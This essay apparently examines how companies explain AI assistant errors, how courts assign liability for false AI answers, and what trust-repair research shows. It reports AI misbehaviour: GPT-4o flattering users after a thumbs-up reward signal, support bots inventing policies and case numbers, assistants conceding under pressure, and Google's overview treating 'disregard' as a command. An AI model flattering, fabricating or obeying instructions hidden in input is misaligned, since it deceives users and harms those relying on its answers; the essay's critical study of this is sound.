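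Search Engine Roundtable found the reply funny because Google was claiming at the time that copyright protected its search results, including overviews. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company can own the wording of a summary whose content came from elsewhere. But claiming the summary as its own work weakens its case for treating the content as someone else's. A German court had already held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

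Companies are likely to blame their assistants' sources more often as AI-written pages fill the web. Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, The Washington Post found major inaccuracies in voter guides produced by chatbots, including nonexistent races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts. Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots had repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. A company could truthfully blame those websites, but a voter given the wrong list of candidates would still need to know why the chatbot had relied on such a site for election information.

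### One component, version or employee

In May 2026, a Google search for the single word "disregard" produced an AI overview that read "Understood. Message disregarded", followed by a large white space that pushed the dictionary definition down the page. "Ignore", "stop" and "remember" had similar effects. The model had evidently treated the search as a command. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) linked the bug to the new AI-centred search that Google had presented three days earlier at its annual developer event.

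Google replied that the bug had nothing to do with the new search and was an issue with AI Overviews, which were "misinterpreting some action-related queries". Anyone could confirm the misinterpretation by typing the words, but outsiders couldn't check whether the new search was involved because they can't see how Google's systems connect. The distinction mattered little to users, since both were Google products at the top of the same page, but it mattered to Google, which had just launched the new search. The bug attracted enough attention that Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, was still explaining it at the end of June, according to MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews* (2026).

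An OpenAI employee gave a similar explanation in September 2026, when ChatGPT's miscount of the e's in "seventeen" turned out to come from an older model.

A company may blame an employee for its assistant's errors. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, into unrelated conversations on X. Some users had asked about things like business software. Within two days xAI stated that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the full statement.

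An altered prompt would explain why the same subject appeared so suddenly in so many unrelated conversations. But xAI did not say who had made the change, why, or exactly what the new instructions were. The public therefore could not check its claim that the change was "unauthorized", a word that shifted the blame from the company to an individual. People were especially curious about who was responsible because Musk himself had promoted similar claims about South Africa.

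Grok told users that "some rogue employee" had edited its instructions. This is not independent evidence, because a chatbot has no memory of who edited them. Grok was probably repeating or embellishing what its maker had just announced.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. One such change could be an accident, but after two in three months, the main weakness is the review process that let both through. xAI conceded in May that someone had circumvented it.

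In response, xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts was an improvement because outsiders could read later changes, although they had to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. Later in 2025, xAI still had to undo changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

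In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers, and some suspected that the company was saving computing power at busy times. Anthropic denied this in a detailed explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which attributed the problem to three bugs. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made unsuitable words likely, so a Thai greeting could appear in an English answer. The third came from a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) and sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

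The misdirected requests look like a smaller problem when a company counts requests than when it counts users. The bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users can be much larger because each user sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misdirected, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The chances were not independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests.

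Outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic's account gave them more information than most such accounts do. It included dates, affected models, code that reproduced one fault, and an admission that the company had failed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. Outsiders could also compare it with the earlier dated notices on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

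The case also shows why a good explanation can take time. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic had worked around a related fault in December 2024. In August it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, which exposed the deeper bug. It published the full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

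### Experimental products

Apple explained very little about a false news alert that its iPhone software generated in December 2024. The software, which condensed several news alerts into one, displayed an alert to some readers falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The alert appeared to come from the BBC, which complained to Apple that month. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary.

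Press groups objected that a label would leave the false headlines in place. After another faulty summary, of Washington Post material, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. A spokesperson told the BBC, "We are working on improvements" (*Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, marked the feature as a beta (an unfinished version released for testing), and warned that it might make mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

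Describing a product as a trial lowers expectations without making any claim about the cause of the error that could turn out to be false. This is fair if people know the product is a trial before they rely on it. In this case, the warning became prominent only after the errors did, and a reader who sees a headline beside the BBC's logo would naturally apply the BBC's standards to it.

Apple's action was nonetheless the most complete in the table for the people it affected, because the feature could not produce another false news alert while it was off. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard it could probably never meet. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never hallucinate,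 other than having people check.

### Admitted mistakes

OpenAI explained the same failure twice in one week. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, reached all users by 25 April 2025. It made the model flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

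The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it "fell short". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the one that followed.

OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the company's training in more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score a model's answers during training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked good on their own, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

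OpenAI then disclosed that, before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Its first account had left this out. But the standard tests looked good, a small group of trial users liked the update, and no test measured flattery directly. OpenAI went ahead, a decision it now described as "the wrong call".

The two accounts are consistent, but someone who read only the first could think that OpenAI had miscalculated in training and learned of the problem from the public. According to the second, there was a warning and people decided to overrule it. By Coombs's reasoning, overruling a warning makes the failure look more preventable and should attract more blame. A company has little reason to invent such a detail, so it is fairly credible even though outsiders can't check it. The technical diagnosis is less certain, and OpenAI called it an early assessment.

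OpenAI disclosed that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress over time, and that a bad result did not directly block a launch. It promised to start treating hallucination, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to hold a model back, even when the measurements are imperfect. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept this promise, because a launch delayed for this reason usually leaves no public trace.

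OpenAI replaced the faulty version within about five days of starting to release it. The 2026 tests of how readily models give up correct answers suggest that the wider tendency to please users has lasted longer, although giving way in an argument is not the same as flattery.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had to explain a decline in quality for the second time. The new complaints concerned Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* listed three causes, none of them among those of 2025:

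- On 4 March it reduced how long the models reasoned by default, because long waits could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".
- On 26 March it changed the program to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
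- On 16 April it told the models to keep their final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and it removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Willison (2026) commented that the many complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not the cause. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, a form of compensation rare among these cases.

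Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true in a narrow sense, since the models did not change on 4 March. But Anthropic had knowingly chosen a default that gave faster answers and performed slightly worse in its own tests. It announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, though most kept the default. People who felt that Claude Code had become less capable were right, and Anthropic's choice of default was part of the cause.

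After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. Seven months later, it reported that neither its tests nor its employees' use had initially reproduced the new problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from them. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have. It said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online had made it possible to find the faults.

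## Can a company say that the user should have checked?

Companies warn users in advance that their AI assistants may make mistakes. According to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the German law firm TCI Law, Google ends its AI Overviews with the words "AI responses may include mistakes" in grey text smaller than the answer. Such warnings support the legal defence that users knew the assistant makes mistakes and so should have checked its answers.

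Courts have held lawyers responsible for checking what an assistant tells them. They have been less willing to accept a company's defence that the user should have checked, especially when the person harmed was a customer using the company's own chatbot or someone who had never used the assistant.

### Lawyers have a duty to check

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got the decisions from ChatGPT. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it was.

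Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He faulted the lawyers for citing cases they had not read and for continuing to defend them after the airline and the court could not find them, but he saw nothing improper in using an AI tool for help.

OpenAI was not a party to the case, so the ruling doesn't show that a warning protects an assistant's maker. It enforced a duty that lawyers already owed to courts before ChatGPT. Most users have no such duty, and no legal database to check answers against. Even lawyers often fail to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by 14 May 2026.

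### A customer can rely on the company's own chatbot

The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price and applied within that period, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

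Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to think that one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

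The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot probably used older technology than a language model, since the conversation happened shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but the tribunal's reasoning applies to either. The case is less informative about disclaimers, because the tribunal did not have to consider a clear warning printed beside the answer.

### People who never used the assistant

A false answer can damage someone who has never used the product and so never saw its disclaimer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), such a person sued and lost. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had given ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. The real complaint had nothing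 to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The judge also refused to find OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a product that it knew could make mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI, but so did the fact that the only known reader had not believed the answer. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

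A year later, a German court was much stricter with Google. LG München I (2026), the judgment of the Munich Regional Court in case 26 O 869/26, describes searches in January 2026 for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious business practices and subscription traps. They had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source they cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

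The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced similar claims.

Google argued in court that it was only displaying information from other websites. German courts generally hold a search engine liable for linked pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 the Munich court decided that this rule did not cover the overviews, which it treated as Google's own statements. Google's AI had organised the material in its own words, added advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

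At the hearing, Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overviews to headlines. German publishers can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article beneath it is accurate. An overview also makes sense on its own, and the court found nothing in these overviews to indicate that they might be unreliable. It added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. TCI Law points out that the judgment does not establish whether Google's small grey notice was already in place, so the court did not clearly decide how much that notice mattered.

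The court prohibited most of the disputed claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not limit the order to Germany. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs but no damages, which the publishers had not asked for in these proceedings.

The order is preliminary, and full proceedings could still lead to a different result. Google said in June that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). TCI Law wrote that it was not known whether Google had appealed within the one month allowed. Google still argues that users can check its answers, and repeated in a statement that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*).

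A second German court followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026, in a case about Google's chat-style AI Mode. Lawyers reported the case in October. People who searched for a former hospital director's name with the German word for being released from duties read in AI Mode that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement (Schebitz, 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*). None of this was true of him. AI Mode had apparently attached his name to events involving another former senior employee of the same hospital.

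The newspaper articles that AI Mode cited did not name the doctor. If they named nobody, as is common in German crime reporting, a reader who followed the links could have taken the articles as confirmation.

The doctor learned of the text from a colleague on 28 August and complained to Google the same day. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google declined to act and that a lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help. The Aachen Regional Court then banned the three versions of the text he had challenged. It held that Google was responsible for the answers because it provided the AI search, and that Google could easily have checked them. The court suggested that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. That is a poor general test, because assistants often retract true statements too when someone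 objects.

*Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, an account by another law firm, Löffel Abrar, notes that the court issued the order without hearing Google first. The order is a preliminary injunction, like the Munich one.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Case | Who relied on the answer | Who was harmed | Whose statement was it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | Lawyers | Their client, the opponent and the court | The lawyers', once they filed it | $5,000 fine |
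| Moffatt | A customer | The same customer | Air Canada's | C$812 award |
| Walters | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, on the evidence | Not the deciding issue | OpenAI won |
| Munich | Unknown | Two publishing companies | Google's | Preliminary injunction |
| Aachen | Unknown | A doctor | Google's | Preliminary injunction |

The Walters and Munich rulings can be reconciled because the claimants sought different remedies, though both cases concern false accusations against people outside the conversation. Walters wanted money, so he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted Google to stop making the false statements, which German law can require even if the company was not at fault. A careful company could therefore win a case like Walters's and still have to remove the false answer in Germany.

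Walters also never asked OpenAI for a correction, while the publishers and the doctor each complained to Google before going to court. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen its limitations, but anyone who typed the publisher's name and accepted Google's suggestion could be shown the accusation. TCI Law calls this "imposed AI", because people who open a search engine may not be looking for an AI's answer and may be less alert to its mistakes.

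Whether an answer counts as the company's own statement can depend on how closely it follows its sources. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume brand's trademark claim over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins". According to *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court did not treat the overviews as Google's own commercial communication because they largely reflected the search results and linked each statement to a result. The rulings are compatible because trademark law and defamation law apply different tests.

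This kind of claim also succeeds only if the overview is false. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed an application by plastic surgeons because the overview they challenged was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. But the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, and also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of these questions nationwide.

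### When the customer has already checked with the company

Customers who doubt something they have read can usually ask the company. If a bot answers, this check may produce another false statement.

This happened to the Cursor customers who received an invented policy in April 2025. The program was logging people out when they switched devices, and some asked customer support why. The bot signed its reply "Sam" and called the logouts "expected behavior" (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

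Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company behind Cursor, acknowledged on Reddit that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response. He apologised for the confusion and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. He later wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the company had refunded the affected customer and now labelled AI-written support emails. The labelling addressed one of the main complaints, that customers had thought Sam, the bot, was a person, but customers can't learn the real policy from a label.

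A similar problem affected Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company emailed a customer to say the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, more than double the price per roll. The "24" was a typing error for 48, so the actual increase was about 5%. When the customer questioned the email, the company's AI agent apologised for the "unclear messaging" and confirmed the wrong price.

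After the news site SmartCompany reported the exchange in July 2026, Who Gives A Crap said it had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction and fixed the cause. The company was still considering what role AI should play in customer support. An employee who saw only the faulty email might have made the same mistake, but could also have noticed that the price had doubled and asked a colleague.

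Neither company suggested in these statements that its customers should have checked, and the customers had already done so by asking the company. Some answers from support bots are almost impossible for a customer to verify. In April 2026, a video creator named Daniel Fisk Bennett asked Meta's support assistant to pass his case to a human, and it gave him a case number. When he accused it of misleading him, it replied that it had made the number up. Assistants often agree with accusations, so this admission proves little, and Bennett had no way to tell which answer was true.

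Blanchard and colleagues use the term "organization-backed AI advisors" for assistants that users reasonably take to be giving information on an organization's behalf. Their June 2026 review separates three things that other studies often mix together: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Few studies involved a real organization's assistant. People plausibly check less when an answer carries a company's name, but no good evidence yet shows how much less.

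The review found that general warnings, among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. According to the review, companies also undermine their own warnings when they advertise an assistant as reliable. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One of its targets, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

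Blanchard and colleagues conclude from cases such as *Mata* and *Moffatt* that disclosing the possibility of error gives organizations only limited legal protection. This is probably right for a company advising its own customers. But the review does not discuss *Walters*, in which warnings helped the company.

### Would liability remove useful answers?

Barely 1% of users click on a source in an AI Overview, according to studies mentioned in The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. A warning can't prevent much harm if hardly anyone acts on it. People who don't click may still doubt what they read, but they are unlikely to discover that an accusation is actually about someone else.

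Google is also in a better position to check than its users. It can compare an overview with the linked pages once and protect everyone who would have seen that overview. Otherwise, each reader has to make the same comparison. In both German cases, pages that the AI cited did not name the person or company it accused, and software could look for that kind of mismatch.

The main argument against holding companies liable is that they would respond by making their assistants less useful. TCI Law suggests that the safest course for Google would be to stop its AI from making any negative statement about people or companies. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would then get no useful answer.

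In the Munich judgment, the court required Google to show that several of the most damaging factual claims were true, and it did not accept anonymous customer reviews as sufficient. A company that can't investigate every dispute may find it cheaper to delete a true warning than to defend it. Dishonest businesses would have the most to gain from complaining.

Both German courts ordered Google to stop making particular statements after it had received specific complaints and failed to correct them. Neither imposed liability for every false answer. TCI Law reads the Munich judgment (LG München I) as making Google liable even without a prior complaint, but the judgment itself is less definite. The judges treated Google as directly responsible, but wrote that one might consider requiring it to review an overview only after a complaint. They left this open because the publishers had complained.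 They rejected Google's proposal to limit its duty to obvious violations, since people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would then have nobody to hold responsible.

Google's later results also suggest that a correction can keep the useful part of an answer. By the time of the judgment, overviews for searches for the publisher and "scam" no longer made the false accusation, but they still warned about the dubious company and told readers not to confuse the publisher with it. This is one example, and Google attributed the change to machine learning, so it doesn't show that such corrections are always easy. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this.

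A duty to investigate specific complaints and correct errors seems a reasonable compromise for false statements about other people. Companies would not have to verify every answer in advance. But the duty would do nothing about harm that occurs before anyone complains, and the doctor in Aachen learned of the error only because a colleague happened to tell him.

Companies have less excuse when their bots misstate company policy, because they already know what the policy is. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot against its refund rules before customers like Moffatt used it.

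## Do apologies, explanations and corrections restore trust?

An apology, an explanation or a correction might help a user decide whether to believe an AI assistant's next answer after a false one. A refund or a court order can make up for the harm, but it doesn't help with that decision. Researchers call apologies, explanations and corrections trust repair, and much of what they know about it comes from experiments with people and robots.

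Trust repair works by changing how people interpret the failure. They ask whether it shows a lack of ability or of honesty, whether the cause lies inside or outside the system, and whether it will happen again. If an assistant invents a reference, a user who thinks it mixed up two real articles will probably judge it less harshly than one who thinks it was bluffing. Users also blame the assistant less if they attribute the error to a bad web page, and they worry less about a bug that engineers have fixed than about a permanent weakness.

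*Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment in which a robot picked up the wrong boxes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The table shows what the robot said and adds an example of a correction.

| Repair | Example | What it can do | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Suggests that the speaker will try to do better | Confirms the error |
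| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Moves the blame elsewhere | Gives no reason to expect improvement |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | Identifies a cause | The cause may look permanent |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Raises expectations | The next error breaks it |
| Correction | "The museum opened in 1986, not 1987" | Replaces the false belief | Leaves other answers in doubt |

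### Lack of ability or lack of honesty?

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested when an apology works better than a denial. The study builds on a difference in how people judge ability and honesty. A bad accountant can't do brilliant work by accident, but a good one can have a bad day, so people infer little about ability from a single failure. They infer much more about honesty from a single dishonest act. Dishonest accountants behave well while someone is watching, but people assume that an honest one never cheats.

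People who apologize admit guilt and signal that they will improve. If they failed through lack of ability, the admission should do little damage to trust and the improvement should seem believable. A denial should work better than an apology after dishonesty, because admitting dishonesty should damage trust more than the apology can repair.

In the first experiment, 200 students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter said that the accountant had reportedly understated a client's income on a tax return, either because she didn't know the tax code or on purpose. The accountant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. As predicted, apologising generally worked better when the accusation was ignorance, and denying worked better when it was dishonesty. This pattern appeared in how students rated her integrity,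 whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how they rated her competence.

In the second experiment, another 444 students also read an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent, and the pattern held. A guilty ruling generally hurt her more if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised. But when the accusation was dishonesty, lying about it did her almost no further harm on most measures. Neither response seems to have restored trust completely, judging by a separate group's ratings before and after hearing the accusation.

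Saying nothing is a poor way to restore trust. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) argues that people who decline to comment leave open whether they are guilty and give no sign that they will improve, and two experiments supported this.

A confident error usually looks like a failure of ability, so this theory favours an apology. But some users may see an invented reference as dishonest. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people judged fictional conversations and were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it got a reservation time wrong than after it made up a journal article. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but had no clear favourite for the made-up article. There, the explanation was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is honest but describes a permanent weakness, which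 may be why it wasn't clearly more popular than a plain "I'm sorry". The experiment measured which apologies people preferred and didn't test whether any of them restored trust.

What someone says after breaking trust matters less once people can see how they behave afterwards. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play a seven-round game for money. In each round, a player could take $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

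Before the third round, some players received a promise that their partner would always return $9. The promise immediately raised the share who passed the money by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round, the difference had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 7 points, because players without a promise had also seen their partner behave well. An apology without a promise had no significant effect.

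Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players had also received a false assurance that the partner would return $12. Among these players, the later promise raised passing by only about 7 points in the third round. Without a later message, the deception reduced passing by an estimated 37 points in the long run, even though the partner behaved equally well afterwards.

These players learned after every round what the partner would have returned, even when they had kept their money. But people who stop using an assistant don't see its later answers, so it could become much more reliable without regaining their trust.

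### When a chatbot corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, a June 2026 study, tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's error. The researchers recruited 120 adults online and split them into three groups of 40. Participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and talked about its favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, each participant received a correction from a web page, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

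The table shows the average fall in belief in the false claim and the average ratings of Drew afterwards, all on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Web page | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The three corrections did not differ significantly in how well they fixed the false belief. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on trustworthiness when it had corrected itself, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual standards. They also rated its expertise higher by a similar amount.

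Many participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty or learning. One said that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real". When Dr. Kerry made the correction instead, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

The study shows that Drew ended up with more credibility than in the other groups, but not that it kept all of it, because nobody rated Drew's credibility before the error. The published statistics imply that the comparisons cover 102 of the 120 participants. The experiment involved only one error in one session.

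Another explanation is that Drew had a better chance to look competent when it corrected itself. It discussed the evidence and gave accurate information about food or sleep, while the other groups got the accurate information from another source. To help separate the two explanations, the study could have included a group in which a web page corrected Drew's mistake and Drew then gave accurate advice on another topic.

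In the same study, a friendly relationship helped only when Drew made the correction. In that group, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38), while the correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the result needs a larger test.

Drew pointed out its mistake without being asked, and its new claim was true. If users treat any self-correction as a sign of honesty, they may also trust an assistant that gives up a correct answer under pressure.

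### Repeated errors and broken promises

In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored trust. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, summed this up as "three strikes and you're out", but that overstates the result, because people may still have some trust in a robot even if it hasn't been fully restored.

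Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found that trust levelled off after repeated failures. Their 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure, but did not change significantly between the second and third. This does not show that trust returned to its starting level. Trust may have levelled off partly because the robot did not fail during the other three puzzles, and because participants knew from the start that it might make minor errors.

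When this robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it admitted a problem than if it carried on as though nothing had happened. A vague admission ("Something might have gone wrong with me") did not earn significantly less trust than a precise one, even though the robot also fixed its mistake when it gave the precise one. The study was small, so it could have missed a difference.

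When a robot fails to pick up a puzzle piece, the user can already see the failure, so admitting it does little further damage to trust. But a user may not notice a chatbot's false answer until the chatbot admits the error. An honest assistant could therefore lose trust that a less honest one would keep by not mentioning the error.

Promising to improve is risky because the assistant may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. No maker of an AI assistant can safely promise that it will never be wrong again. If 1% of its answers are wrong, independently of each other, a user who reads 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at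 least one error. A narrower promise, such as never again misstating a particular refund rule, is much easier to keep.

Denial also becomes harder when people have seen the failure. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a robot that promised not to immobilise their spaceship and then broke the promise. The robot either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated, and afterwards either apologised or denied having done it. Players could retaliate in the next round. Of the 21 who had heard about the wrong button and received an apology, 3 retaliated, compared with 12 of the 20 who had heard the celebration and then the denial.

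In a questionnaire after the game, an apology earned more trust than a denial when the robot had claimed to have hit the wrong button (3.5 compared with 2.7 out of 7). When the robot had celebrated, the two responses did not differ significantly. The advantage Kim and colleagues found for denying dishonesty may therefore depend on the audience not having seen what happened.

An explanation may take time to work. In Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot partner temporarily refused to help. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell from about 8 to below 5 out of 10 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among those given the fuller explanation, but only to 6.2 among those told that the robot was busy. This finding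 may not apply to false answers, because the robot had a good reason to refuse and an assistant usually has no good reason for its error.

Findings conflict on whether blaming an outside cause helps restore trust. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot that ignored directions regained most trust by blaming external factors. *Who's Sorry Now* cites research in which accepting responsibility, for example by admitting that an internal module had failed, preserved trust better than shifting the blame. It also cites a possible explanation for the conflict. Kim and Song found that human-like agents did better when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed their surroundings.

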